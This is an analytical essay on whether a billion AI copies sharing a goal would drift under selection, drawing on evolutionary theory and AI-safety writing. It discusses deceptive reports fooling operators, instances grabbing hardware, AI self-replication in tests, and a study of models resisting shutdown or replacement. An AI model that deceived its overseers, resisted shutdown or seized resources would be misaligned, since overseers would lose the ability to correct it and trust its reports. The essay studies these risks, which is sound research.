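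Taxation is even harder across interstellar distances, because a singleton could not collect taxes or inspect new copies in time. Bostrom proposes giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require that all descendants share the desire. Standards of verification would rise as technology improved. This solution relies mostly on prevention, which he had called a non-starter. He could reply that preserving one desire through ages of learning and upgrading is easier than preserving a whole character. But if descendants can reliably inherit a desire to obey the law, the billion instances could presumably inherit a desire to cure diseases just as reliably, and would then have much less need of a singleton to keep them pursuing it.

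## The case that designed and supervised AI barely evolves

Hanson and Bostrom both treat selection as a powerful force that a population of copies must either accept or suppress. Other writers think selection is usually weak in anything that people design and supervise. If so, the billion instances could keep their goal without a singleton or a system of taxes.

### How strong selection would be

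The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a general version of this argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was answering the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. He asked how much pressure there would be, and measured it with Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

change in the average of a characteristic = covariance of that characteristic with relative fitness.

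Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, so it is small if either hardly varies. Suppose half of the billion instances grab hardware and leave 1.05 copies for every one the others leave. The covariance is then about 0.012, and the share of grabbers rises from 50% to 51.2% in one generation. If only one instance in a million grabs hardware, the share rises by about 0.000005 percentage points. If no instance does, the covariance is zero and the share doesn't change, however scarce the hardware is.

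To produce complex new abilities, selection also has to continue in the same direction for many generations. Yudkowsky lists several conditions for this, and most designed things fail at least one:

| Condition | Companies | Encrypted nanodevices | The billion instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful inheritance over many generations | No | Yes | Yes, for whatever the operators copy |
| Large differences in characteristics | Yes | No | Depends on memories, prompts and further training |
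| Large differences in copying | Yes | No | Depends on how operators choose what to copy |
| Frequent replacement of much of the population | No | Only until materials run out | Yes, every week |

A company can spin off another company, but it can't duplicate its chief executive. If companies hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, selection can accumulate changes over only about four generations. A gene with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population. DNA has roughly one error per 100 million letters per generation, so the gene lasts long enough to spread and for other genes to build on it. Yudkowsky concludes that the complex features of companies come mainly from the people who design them, and that bankruptcy only removes some of the failures.

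The argument concerns nanodevices, microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. One safety proposal was to encrypt their building instructions so that a single error would scramble everything. Some errors could still get through, because a robot arm that fails to attach one atom might build an offspring whose arm has the same fault. But such a fault would hardly affect the rate of copying. Yudkowsky imagines a mutant that copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. It would need about 3,200 years of uninterrupted copying to double its numbers relative to the others. If every device copied itself every 1,000 seconds, a single device's descendants would outnumber the atoms in the visible universe after three days, so they would run out of materials long before selection had any noticeable effect.

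The billion instances are more exposed to natural selection than either companies or nanodevices, because they are copied exactly and replaced every week. Whether they evolve depends mostly on how much they differ. Even if operators encrypted the weights, inherited memories could still introduce differences, as the faulty robot arm does. Unlike a missing atom, a sentence in memory can completely change an instance's behaviour.

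A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that important changes don't always require complex new abilities, which further limits the argument. If a nanodevice has a circuit that stops it from replicating, one mutation that disables the circuit is enough to start runaway replication. The same might be true of AI instances. Training has already taught them to plan and persuade, so selection would only have to change what they use these abilities for, and deleting one sentence from a prompt might do that.

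### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they think we can infer little about the result from this, since dog breeding meets them too. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, variation is plentiful, changes are small, and offspring inherit their features only from their parents. Marginal cases include most computer viruses, which reproduce but produce no new variants, and empires, which grow at different rates without having definite offspring.

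AI development differs greatly from the clearest cases of natural selection. Companies borrow one another's innovations, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers can also replace a whole design instead of changing it a little at a time. Above all, intelligent agents design the variants and choose which to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the choosing more important than the designing, because even random variation will produce tame animals if breeders keep only the tame ones.

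They therefore compare AI to domesticated animals, which they define as animals whose reproduction people control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them, and many breeds are now obedient, which is the opposite of selfish. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI systems evolve, and then predicts selfishness, which follows only if nobody directs the selection.

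Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since an army could breed AI systems to kill efficiently. Competition between companies could also lead to results that no breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries, because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its engineers understand it poorly. Still, breeding can work without full understanding, as when farmers bred potatoes for centuries without knowing about genes, although the plants were occasionally poisonous.

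Their reassurance depends on supervision. If AI systems reproduced on their own and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this going feral. A reader of one of Boudry's later essays added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI systems might also start out docile, but they could lose that docility sooner, because a thousand generations would take only about 19 years if a new generation appeared every week, compared with a couple of thousand years for dogs.

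The argument is about selfishness and dominance, but a population could lose its shared goal without developing either. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and even sycophantic. If the operators of the billion instances copied whichever ones sent the most encouraging reports, they would select for flattery. The resulting instances would be fully domesticated but might cure fewer patients than their ancestors did.

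### What AI developers select

Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, also compares AI to domestic animals, but he doubts that AI development involves anything like an organism. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he points out that in nature whole animals survive or die, so their every ability must be compatible with staying alive. AI developers select weights that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and training procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and none of these choices rewards a running system for continuing to exist.

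Training also differs from natural selection. It repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts in the direction that reduces errors. Even a poor intermediate version helps, because its errors determine the next adjustment, whereas an animal that dies before reproducing contributes nothing to the next generation.

Drexler describes fleet learning, in which many instances pool their experience and developers use it to update the weights that all the instances share. Knowledge accumulates, but no instance has descendants of its own. If the billion instances worked this way, one that learned to request extra hardware could not pass the habit on to its own line of copies. The habit would spread to the others only if the update kept it in the shared weights.

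Selection could still act on the pool of training records. If instances with more hardware produce more records, and developers give every record equal weight in training, each update will overrepresent the habit of requesting hardware. The habit could then spread through the fleet even though no instance has reproduced. Developers who noticed the problem could correct for it by giving each instance equal weight instead.

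Drexler claims only that survival drives don't arise by default from current methods. He accepts that AI systems can learn self-preserving behaviour from human writing, and that some designs could produce it. He is more worried that selection will produce systems that please people in harmful ways, as social media algorithms did when companies optimised them for engagement.

Long-running agents that rewrite themselves fit his description less well. Rana and Singh cite *Continual Harness*, a paper about an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. They want regulators to check five properties of any such deployment: whether it can start new instances, whether changes to prompts, memories or code persist, whether it generates variants, whether some variants do better than others, and whether it can use outside tools and computers. A model that answers questions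 and keeps no memory has few of these properties, but the billion instances could have all five.

### The exchange in PNAS

In a 2026 letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry applied the domestication argument to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning about evolvable AI and argued that they exaggerated how close the danger was. The letter condensed his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, in which he observed that people control selection even in the methods that look most like natural evolution. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code, but their chances of leaving offspring depend largely on their scores on coding tests that people chose.

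The essay also answers two objections. The first is that nobody controls the copying of openly available models, since countless users select them for different purposes. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. This reply is good where users' tastes conflict, but a talent for impressing whoever is judging would help a system whatever almost any user's tastes were.

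The second objection is that breeding AI systems for intelligence makes them harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can win only by making better moves, whereas an AI instance that needs an operator's approval to be copied can get it by being more persuasive as well as by doing better work.

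Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July, stressing that tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. In a large population, rare failures can add up. If a new variant completes 10,000 test tasks without a disaster, inspectors can be 95% confident only that it causes disasters in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such tasks. If a billion instances each did one such task a week, there could still be up to about 300,000 disasters a week.

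Müller and colleagues also argued that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. This could turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem scenario. They noted that AI models have already copied themselves in tests, although they didn't attribute this to evolution.

The two sides also disagreed about the original paper's comparison with the COVID-19 pandemic, which asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus's lineage had evolved in the wild for an immensely long time, whereas people have controlled AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans were known beforehand and that stricter regulation could have restricted them.

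Later in July, Boudry conceded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders will probably have to judge AI systems by their behaviour, and that this carries some risk. But he said the same had been true of dog breeding for thousands of years. He also rejected the appeal to precaution, because refusing a technology can do harm too. One of his examples was opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. He still supported a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and expected people to need domesticated AI systems to hunt down feral ones.

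Boudry argues that a language model only appears to deceive, because it imitates people who do. A moth with deceptive wing markings has no conscious intentions either, but moths with better markings leave more offspring. He sees no similar feedback for a deployed language model, because fooling people doesn't affect its future copies.

This may be true of a model that answers customers' questions, but it wouldn't be true of the billion instances if operators copied the ones with the best reports. An instance that exaggerated its results would then leave more copies, and the copies would inherit the habit, so the deception would meet Boudry's own standard. Boudry and Friederich asked why designers would not respond while deception built up over many generations. One possible answer is that designers respond only to the deception they detect, which leaves the deception that is harder to detect.

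Both sides agree that unsupervised evolution would be dangerous and that the people who choose what to copy must rely largely on behaviour. They disagree about whether those people are really in control and whether judging by behaviour is good enough. The answer to the second question partly settles the first. Suppose operators must approve every new instance but base their decisions on reports the instances write. The operators formally control all copying, yet an instance that writes misleading reports can influence every decision they make.

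Judging by behaviour works well for traits that show up often and are hard to fake. A farmer can measure a cow's milk every day, and the cow can't produce extra milk only for inspections. The number of patients who recover after treatment is a similar measure, if someone other than the instances counts them. Behaviour is a much poorer guide to what an instance would do in a rare emergency, or when it believed nobody was watching.

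### When the breeder is an AI population

People could hardly judge a billion instances themselves, so they would probably leave much of the judging to other instances. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* assumes that people decide which AI systems receive computing power, while the systems design their successors. If AI systems also allocate the computing power, people control neither step.

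Boudry and Friederich don't think this would make selection blind. They expect advanced AI systems to plan their own development at least as carefully as people breed animals, and they ask why a superintelligence would submit to clumsy trial and error. AI breeders would also have some advantages over animal breeders, because they could test a candidate in millions of simulated situations, compare its files with the original, and restore an earlier version if something went wrong.

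But dog breeders aren't descended from the dogs they choose. When a population breeds itself, the breeders' standards are also inherited, so selection can change them. Suppose that each of the billion instances chooses one instance to copy every week. Most choose at random among equally good candidates. One line has a slight bias, perhaps because its members find reports in their own style more convincing. One time in twenty they choose a member of their own line, and otherwise they choose at random like everyone else. If the line's share of the population is *p*, its share in the next generation is

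*p* + 0.05*p*(1 − *p*).

While the line is rare, it grows by about 5% a week. Starting from one instance in a million, it would make up half of the population in a little over five years. Its members do not have to do better research or intend to spread. Each of their choices looks reasonable because the candidates are equally good.

With foresight, the instances could prevent this by noticing the bias and agreeing to correct it. That would be harder for a billion instances than for a single superintelligence redesigning itself, because they would have to act together while a growing number of them shared the bias. Humans have not managed anything similar. They control their livestock's breeding far more closely than their own, which Boudry and Friederich attribute to limited knowledge and technology as well as moral objections.

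The instances might have fewer moral objections, but they would still need breeders whose standards didn't depend on which instances had recently been copied most. Operators could provide such breeders by starting every inspector from the same protected version of the original and never copying an inspector after it had started work. The domestication argument would then apply much as it does to dogs, because the breeders would not be part of the population they were breeding.

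## The case that copies would hold together as one agent

Some writers expect AI copies to police one another, because copies of one original start with the same aims and have unusually good reasons to trust each other. Operators would then need fewer inspectors. On this view, selection might even protect a shared goal, since groups of loyal copies would outcompete copies that look after themselves.

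### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010) makes this argument about uploads in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Much of the benefit comes from deleting copies. People work far better when they aren't tired, bored or distracted. An employer could save an upload's state at her best moment, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the employer could save a new state once the upload had learned the background, and start the short-lived copies from there. An upload who cared mostly about herself would try to escape deletion, but a member of a superorganism would accept it.

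Loyal uploads would also be useful for experiments. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would damage the mind, but a few might improve it.

Hanson argued that competition would push uploads' wages down to the cost of their hardware. In such a market, a line of copies that is modestly more productive can outbid the others for computers, and uploads who insist on their own survival can no longer afford to run. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to dominate if nobody regulates the market. An improved upload who copied herself freely would also drive down her own wages, but a superorganism's members share aims, so they could limit their copying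 without a court to enforce a licence.

To keep its members loyal, the group would run copies of a saved state through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software directly. Each copy would then work for a limited time and agree to be deleted before its values could drift. For the billion instances, this would mean starting every replacement from a tested saved state instead of from the instance that had just finished. An instance that had started grabbing hardware would not be copied, so its replacement would not inherit the habit.

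A group that stays loyal by deleting everything its members learn can't get better at its work. But if it turns its best performers into templates, it could select for hardware grabbing if that habit raises research output, and every new instance would then have it. Shulman sees a related danger that competing superorganisms may all adopt changes that raise output at some risk to their sanity or values, if falling behind means ruin.

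Shulman's argument doesn't require uploads to feel anything for their copies. Some people think survival consists in psychological continuity, which a copy would provide. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Even an upload who cared only about her own future selves would care about them equally, so she would want them to care about each other equally and could train them to do so.

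### Clans

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a society of uploads in which all the copies of one human form a clan. He expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Uploads would trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins, so clans would raise money, accept legal liability, negotiate wages and take part in politics as units. Hanson also expects selection to favour personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves.

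But Hanson doesn't think a common origin is enough to keep a clan of copies united. The clan also has to keep its members from arguing or competing with each other. In the blog post *Cooperate or Specialize*, he adds that the rest of society would be wary of such clans. Industrial economies gave up much of the cooperation that family clans offered, because clans favoured relatives and discouraged people from moving to work that suited them better. Hanson expects firms and cities of uploads to restrain copy clans for the same reasons. This weakens the prediction that the most united groups always win.

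The billion instances are all copies of one original, so none of them would lose work to a copy of a different original. But they would all share the original's weaknesses. Operators might introduce some variety to compensate, which would give selection differences to act on.

### Hamilton's rule for copies

Biologists explain sacrifice among relatives with an idea that William Hamilton published in 1964. Noe, who applies it to family firms, describes an individual's inclusive fitness as its own fitness plus everyone else's, weighted by how closely they are related. Hamilton's rule follows from this. A tendency to make sacrifices spreads when

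*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness.

If an instance gives up its hardware and leaves no copy so that another instance can leave 1.2 extra copies, *c* is 1 and *b* is 1.2. Selection opposes this sacrifice between full siblings, where *rb* is 0.6, but favours it between exact copies, where *rb* is 1.2.

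| Relationship | Relatedness | Benefit needed to repay a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1 | More than 1 |
| Full siblings | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| First cousins | 1/8 | More than 8 |
| Unrelated | 0 | No benefit is enough |

At a relatedness of 1, a copy gains from any sacrifice that helps the other copies more in total than it harms the copy itself, however small the difference and however many copies share the benefit. The essay *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* imagines that this might lead some clans of human clones to develop codes of honour under which members who failed would kill themselves to free resources for the rest.

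Relatedness in the rule doesn't mean overall similarity, though. It measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the tendency to help. If a fraction *p* of the population are helpers, and a fraction *q* of those who receive help are helpers, then

*r* = (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

While all billion instances help equally, selection neither favours nor opposes helping, because there is no variation. If 1% of them become deviants who accept help but never give it, and the helpers give hardware to anyone who asks, then *q* equals *p* and *r* is zero. Helping then declines, even though all the instances descend from the same original and share nearly all their files.

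With *b* at 1.2, helping spreads only if *r* exceeds 5/6, which requires *q* to exceed about 99.83%. The deviants are 1% of the population but must receive less than 0.17% of the help. Loyal copies therefore need to either recognise each other or help only their own most recent copies, which have had little time to change.

### Copies that come to disagree

Hamilton's rule describes what selection favours, but intelligent copies also act on their beliefs and aims. Copies loyal to the same goal may disagree just because they have learned different things. Suppose one copy spends a month on malaria vaccines and another on mosquito control, and each finds good evidence that its own approach saves more lives. If both want the same hardware, neither has a reason to give way.

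Copies that disagree could settle the matter by pooling their evidence, unless they understand the goal differently. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes two minds that merge to promote communism and then discover that one favours Leninism and the other Maoism. Similarly, one copy might take curing diseases to mean saving as many lives as possible, and another to mean eradicating as many diseases as possible. Their instructions didn't specify which, so the difference appears only when the two aims conflict.

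A copy may also value its own continuation above that of its type. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested how this depends on what a model takes "I" to mean. They trained versions of five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues each. Depending on the version, the dialogues told the model that it was its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or value judgements.

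The researchers then described a maintainer who wanted to shut the model down and give its work to an equally capable substitute, either an identical copy or an unrelated system. In another scenario, the model could approve an extra copy of itself that would do no useful work. The table gives average approval rates.

| What the model takes itself to be | Replacement by an identical copy | Replacement by an unrelated system | A needless extra copy of itself |
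|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Its running instance | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The models without added training rejected an identical replacement about half the time, and were slightly more likely to accept an unrelated one. Being copies evidently didn't make them favor each other. The same may be true of commercial models. According to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified more with particular instances of itself than with all of them together.

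However, a small amount of training greatly changed the models' answers. This supports the claim in *The Artificial Self* that an AI's model of itself affects its behaviour, and it suggests that developers could train the billion instances to accept replacement. But models that could see themselves in many places at once also approved needless copies about three times as often as before. If instances had any say over copying, selection would favour that preference. The models only chose between options in hypothetical scenarios, so nobody yet knows whether the effects would last through months of real work.

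### One mind or many copies

Whether the billion instances count as one agent also depends on how their designers connect them. Arbel and colleagues point out that what people call a single AI agent is often already a group of instances working together and running on several models. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes between sharing weights, sharing internal activity and sharing a reward in training. For example, trainers could give two instances of one model different parts of a maths problem and reward both only if their combined work solves it, which would encourage them to help each other. If the trainers instead rewarded each instance for outdoing the other, they might learn to compete despite having identical weights.

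The billion instances could range from parts of one mind that share a memory and constantly exchange signals to separate copies that share only a goal.

| | One mind on many machines | Many copies with one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of copying | The whole mind | A single instance |
| How differences arise | Hardware faults, broken links, parts that specialise | Separate experience, edited prompts, further training |
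| How the system corrects them | Constant exchange, common memory, votes among duplicate parts | Comparison with a reference, pooled memories, deletion and replacement |
| What delay costs | Any thought that spans the gap slows down | Each copy thinks at full speed, but corrections arrive late |

Signal delay limits how far a single mind can spread. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to go halfway round the Earth and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. If a thought requires 100 successive signals between two halves of a mind, it takes at least 6.7 seconds when the halves are on opposite sides of the Earth, and 5 to 37 hours when one is on Mars. The limit is tighter for faster minds. Hanson estimates that uploads who run at a thousand times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. To them, a signal from the other side of the Earth would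 seem to take over a minute.

Separate copies tolerate distance much better. A correction from Earth takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a copy there that made one decision a second would make at most about 1,300 decisions before it arrived. That delay could matter in an emergency, but it is a tiny part of a generation that lasts a week. At the nearest star, about 4.2 light years away, a correction would arrive about 220 generations late.

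A distributed mind can also split into separate minds. Sotala and Valpola note that between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the human brain. When surgeons cut them, each half has its own knowledge, preferences and attention. A long network failure might split an artificial mind in the same way.

Sotala and Valpola propose connecting separate minds until they share their memories, perhaps with several streams of attention running at once. Minds that merged could check that they were really committed to the same goal, and none could leave the work to the others. This would resolve many innocent disagreements among the billion instances. However, Sotala and Valpola warn that an enemy might build a flawed mind to join a merger. A deviant instance that concealed its aims could get in the same way, and would then have access to everyone's memories.

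### Competition inside one mind

Parts of a single mind can compete too. Sotala and Valpola describe a theory of attention in which brain areas support rival interpretations of what the senses detect. The interpretation with the most support from neighbouring areas wins, and most areas then represent the same object. This contest helps to unify the mind, but it isn't natural selection, because the winning interpretation leaves no copies to compete in the next one.

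Selection could begin within a distributed mind if the mind copied its successful parts. For example, it might run a thousand planning routines, with a supervising routine that every hour duplicates the ones it rates as most useful and deletes the others. The duplicates would inherit their originals' methods, so a routine that is good at getting high ratings would spread, even though outsiders would see only one mind. Hanson raised this kind of internal replication in 1998.

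Living cells face the same problem. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) explains that genes in a cell compete for energy and for the molecules that read them and build proteins. Selection among cells has favoured controls that coordinate the genes. These controls sometimes fail. In a few species, cancer cells have escaped their original host and now evolve as independent lineages that spread from animal to animal.

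Even if minds merged completely, competition might continue between aims instead of individuals. Sotala and Valpola consider a future in which merged minds have traded memories until they all know nearly the same things and differ only in their ultimate aims. Individuals would have almost disappeared, so it might make more sense to talk about the resources devoted to each aim than about separate minds.

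### When the group itself evolves

Competition between groups can hold a group together if selection acts on whole groups. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to groups. Honeybee colonies meet these conditions, but human societies don't, because they grow and replace one another without leaving offspring societies that resemble them.

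Biologists call the appearance of a new unit of this kind a transition in individuality. The transition is fraternal when relatives combine, as single cells did to form the first multicellular organisms, and egalitarian when unrelated partners combine, as two kinds of microbe did to form the ancestor of plant and animal cells. A group of AI copies would be a fraternal case. According to Rainey, the main difficulty in such cases is explaining how the group comes to reproduce as a unit.

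Rainey reports an experiment in which researchers controlled how communities of bacteria reproduced. They filled 60 wells with equal mixtures of red and green bacteria that were identical except for their color and the green ones' slightly faster growth. Every two days they discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each survivor, using samples of about 100 cells. When they chose the survivors at random, green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, the mixtures persisted because selection between communities overcame the faster growth of green cells within them.

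Operators could similarly divide the billion instances into a thousand teams of a million, regularly close the half of the teams that cured the fewest patients, and start two new teams from each survivor. Teams full of instances that grab hardware would cure few patients and disappear. Starting each new team from a single instance would help, because its members would begin alike and most of the differences would lie between teams. Someone outside the teams would still have to count the cures accurately for as long as selection continued within the teams.

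A single group of a billion copies that never divides gets no such protection, however well it coordinates. Shulman's argument that competition with selfish uploads favours loyalty therefore has a gap, because that pressure ends once a superorganism has defeated all its competitors. The superorganism then has to police its own members, as Bostrom's singleton does.

Competition between groups can also favour the wrong goal. In his 2026 paper, Rainey suggests that businesses might begin to reproduce if AI systems stored their routines, knowledge and training methods. Someone could copy such a system to a new place, where it would recruit people and build a similar business. Selection would then favour whatever made these businesses multiply. In past evolutionary transitions, the parts lost much of their independence, as when free-living microbes became the mitochondria that supply our cells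 with energy. Instances inside a successful business might work together perfectly and still put winning contracts ahead of curing people.

### Unity within groups and conflict between them

Loyalty to a group doesn't extend to its rivals. *Beware Extended Family* describes how people in most farming societies trusted their clans but not outsiders, whom they felt little obligation to treat fairly. AI copies on Earth and Mars might come to interpret their shared goal differently, until each group regarded the other as deviant.

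Shulman argues that superorganisms might be especially willing to fight. Two powers might each be able to destroy the other in a surprise attack, but lose 90% of their own population to the retaliation. Attacking would give each self-interested citizen a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism would lose copies that it could soon replace using hardware captured in the war.

Shulman also suggests how superorganisms could make peace. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run in open-source software designed to prevent tampering. The inspectors could send only short public messages, and regular resets to a saved state would stop them from using any secrets they had learned. Any inspector could alert the world to a violation. If enough superorganisms joined, they would form a singleton, so he ends up close to Bostrom's position.

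The same methods could maintain a permanent tyranny, with one loyal copy to watch every other resident. A singleton might also come too late, since competition could change the uploads' values before they agreed to form one. Shulman therefore recommends selecting and testing the earliest uploads very carefully, while people can still influence those uploads' values.

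## How fast a deviant lineage would spread

Testing the earliest copies carefully, as Shulman recommends, does not protect against deviants that appear later. How fast these deviants multiply largely determines whether anyone could stop them. Biologists have worked out most of the mathematics of how genes spread, and it applies equally well to AI copies that pass on their differences.

### Growth in odds

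The simplest way to follow a deviant line is by its odds, the number of deviant instances for each loyal one. Let *s* be the deviants' copying advantage, so that a deviant leaves 1 + *s* copies for every copy a loyal instance leaves. Each generation then multiplies the odds by 1 + *s*, and after *t* generations

odds = starting odds × (1 + *s*)ᵗ.

Deviants make up half of the population when the odds reach 1. A single deviant among a billion instances starts at odds of one in a billion, so its lineage needs ln(10⁹)/ln(1 + *s*) generations to reach half, where ln is the natural logarithm.

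| Advantage *s* | Generations to reach half | Time at one week per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | About 20,700 | 400 years |
| 0.01 | About 2,080 | 40 years |
| 0.1 | 217 | 4 years |

Most of this time passes while the deviants are rare. With a 10% advantage, they need 145 weeks to reach a million, which is only 0.1% of the population, and then 72 more to reach half. A larger population adds little time for the same reason. Deviants would need only 72 weeks longer to reach half of a trillion instances than half of a billion.

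This growth is a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of the odds against time, and the line's slope gives the advantage. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* uses this method to measure competition between two strains of bacteria that live inside fly cells. Overseers could do the same if they knew which habit to count. If they counted 40 deviants one week and 100 ten weeks later, they could infer an advantage of about 9.6% and expect the deviants to reach half of the population in roughly another three and a half years.

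The line is straight only while *s* stays constant. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, explains that *s* can depend on how common a variant is or how crowded the population is. Deviants that survive by persuading loyal instances to give up their hardware would do worse as loyal instances became scarce. If deviants were only better at claiming empty hardware first, they would lose that advantage once the data centres were full.

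### Selection and faulty transmission

The version of Price's equation that Yudkowsky used counts only differences in copying. The full equation also covers mistakes in passing a characteristic on. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sets it out as

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The symbols have the following meanings here:

- *z* is an instance's loyalty to the goal, which is 1 for a loyal instance and 0 for a deviant one.
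- z̄ is the average of *z*, and therefore the loyal share of the population. Δz̄ is its change in one generation.
- *w* is relative fitness, the number of copies an instance leaves divided by the average number.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and loyalty, which is negative if loyal instances leave fewer copies.
- Δ*z* is the average loyalty of an instance's copies minus its own loyalty.
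- E means the average over all instances.

The covariance is the effect of selection, and the last term is the effect of transmission. If deviants have a 10% advantage and one in a thousand copies of a loyal instance comes out deviant, the loyal share changes as follows in one generation:

| Loyal share now | Change from selection | Change from faulty transmission |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | −0.1 percentage points |
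| 99% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 50% | −2.4 | −0.05 |

Copying errors start the decline of the shared goal, but selection soon causes most of it. More accurate copying therefore helps most before any deviants exist, and does little to slow a deviant lineage that has already spread.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of any population. It divides a change into parts but, as Gardner stresses, it does not predict what *s* will be next year. Gardner also points out that transmission matters only when copies differ systematically from their originals. Errors in both directions would cancel out, but a random change to a carefully worded goal is much more likely to damage it than to improve it.

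### The chance that one variant takes over

Most new lines die out early, even favoured ones. The only instance with a useful new habit may crash before anyone copies it. A rule of thumb called Haldane's formula puts the chance that a single favoured variant eventually takes over at about

2*s*/ρ²,

where ρ² is the variance in the number of copies that instances leave. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, prove it for a class of large populations. If operators choose an instance at random whenever they need a copy, ρ² is about 1 and the chance is about 2*s*. A variant with a 1% advantage then has a 2% chance.

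*Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested the 2*s* rule by following a single variant in a simulated population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of *s*. The results matched 2*s* for small advantages and fell below it for larger ones. With random copying and a 10% advantage, the chance is about 18% rather than the 20% given by the rule.

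A variant's chance of spreading can depend heavily on how operators make copies. If they pick one instance in a thousand and make a thousand copies of each, the variance in copies per instance, ρ², is about 1,000, and a variant with a 10% advantage has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of spreading. But if they pick the variant, it has a thousand copies at once.

A large population also produces many new changes. If *N* instances each leave one copy on average, and a fraction *u* of the copies carry a new change of some kind, then *Nu* changes arise in each generation. *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* gives the rate at which such changes take over the population, *K*, as *Nu* multiplied by the chance that each one takes over.

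| Effect of the change on copying | Chance that one new variant takes over | Takeovers per generation, *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | About 2*s* | About 2*sNu* |
| Neutral | 1/*N* | *u* |
| Disfavoured | Almost zero if *N* is large | Almost zero if *N* is large |

Among a billion instances, if one copy in a million acquires a habit with a 1% advantage, a thousand such lineages start every week. Most die out by chance, but about 20 survive, so chance won't protect the shared goal for long.

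If a change is neutral, meaning it doesn't affect copying, every instance has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole later population, so a new variant's chance is 1/*N*. A bigger population produces proportionally more changes, but each is proportionally less likely to take over. Allen, Sample and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed* that the population size therefore cancels out: *K* = *Nu* × 1/*N* = *u*.

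If one copy in a thousand loses a clause of the goal that doesn't affect copying, and nobody restores it, about 63% of instances on average will have lost it after 1,000 generations, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. The loss spreads this quickly because many instances lose the clause independently. Chance alone would take far longer to spread one instance's error to all the others. *Frail Hypotheses in Evolutionary Biology* cites the classical estimate for animals, which is 4*N* generations for a population of *N*. For a billion instances with weekly generations, that would be about 77 million years.

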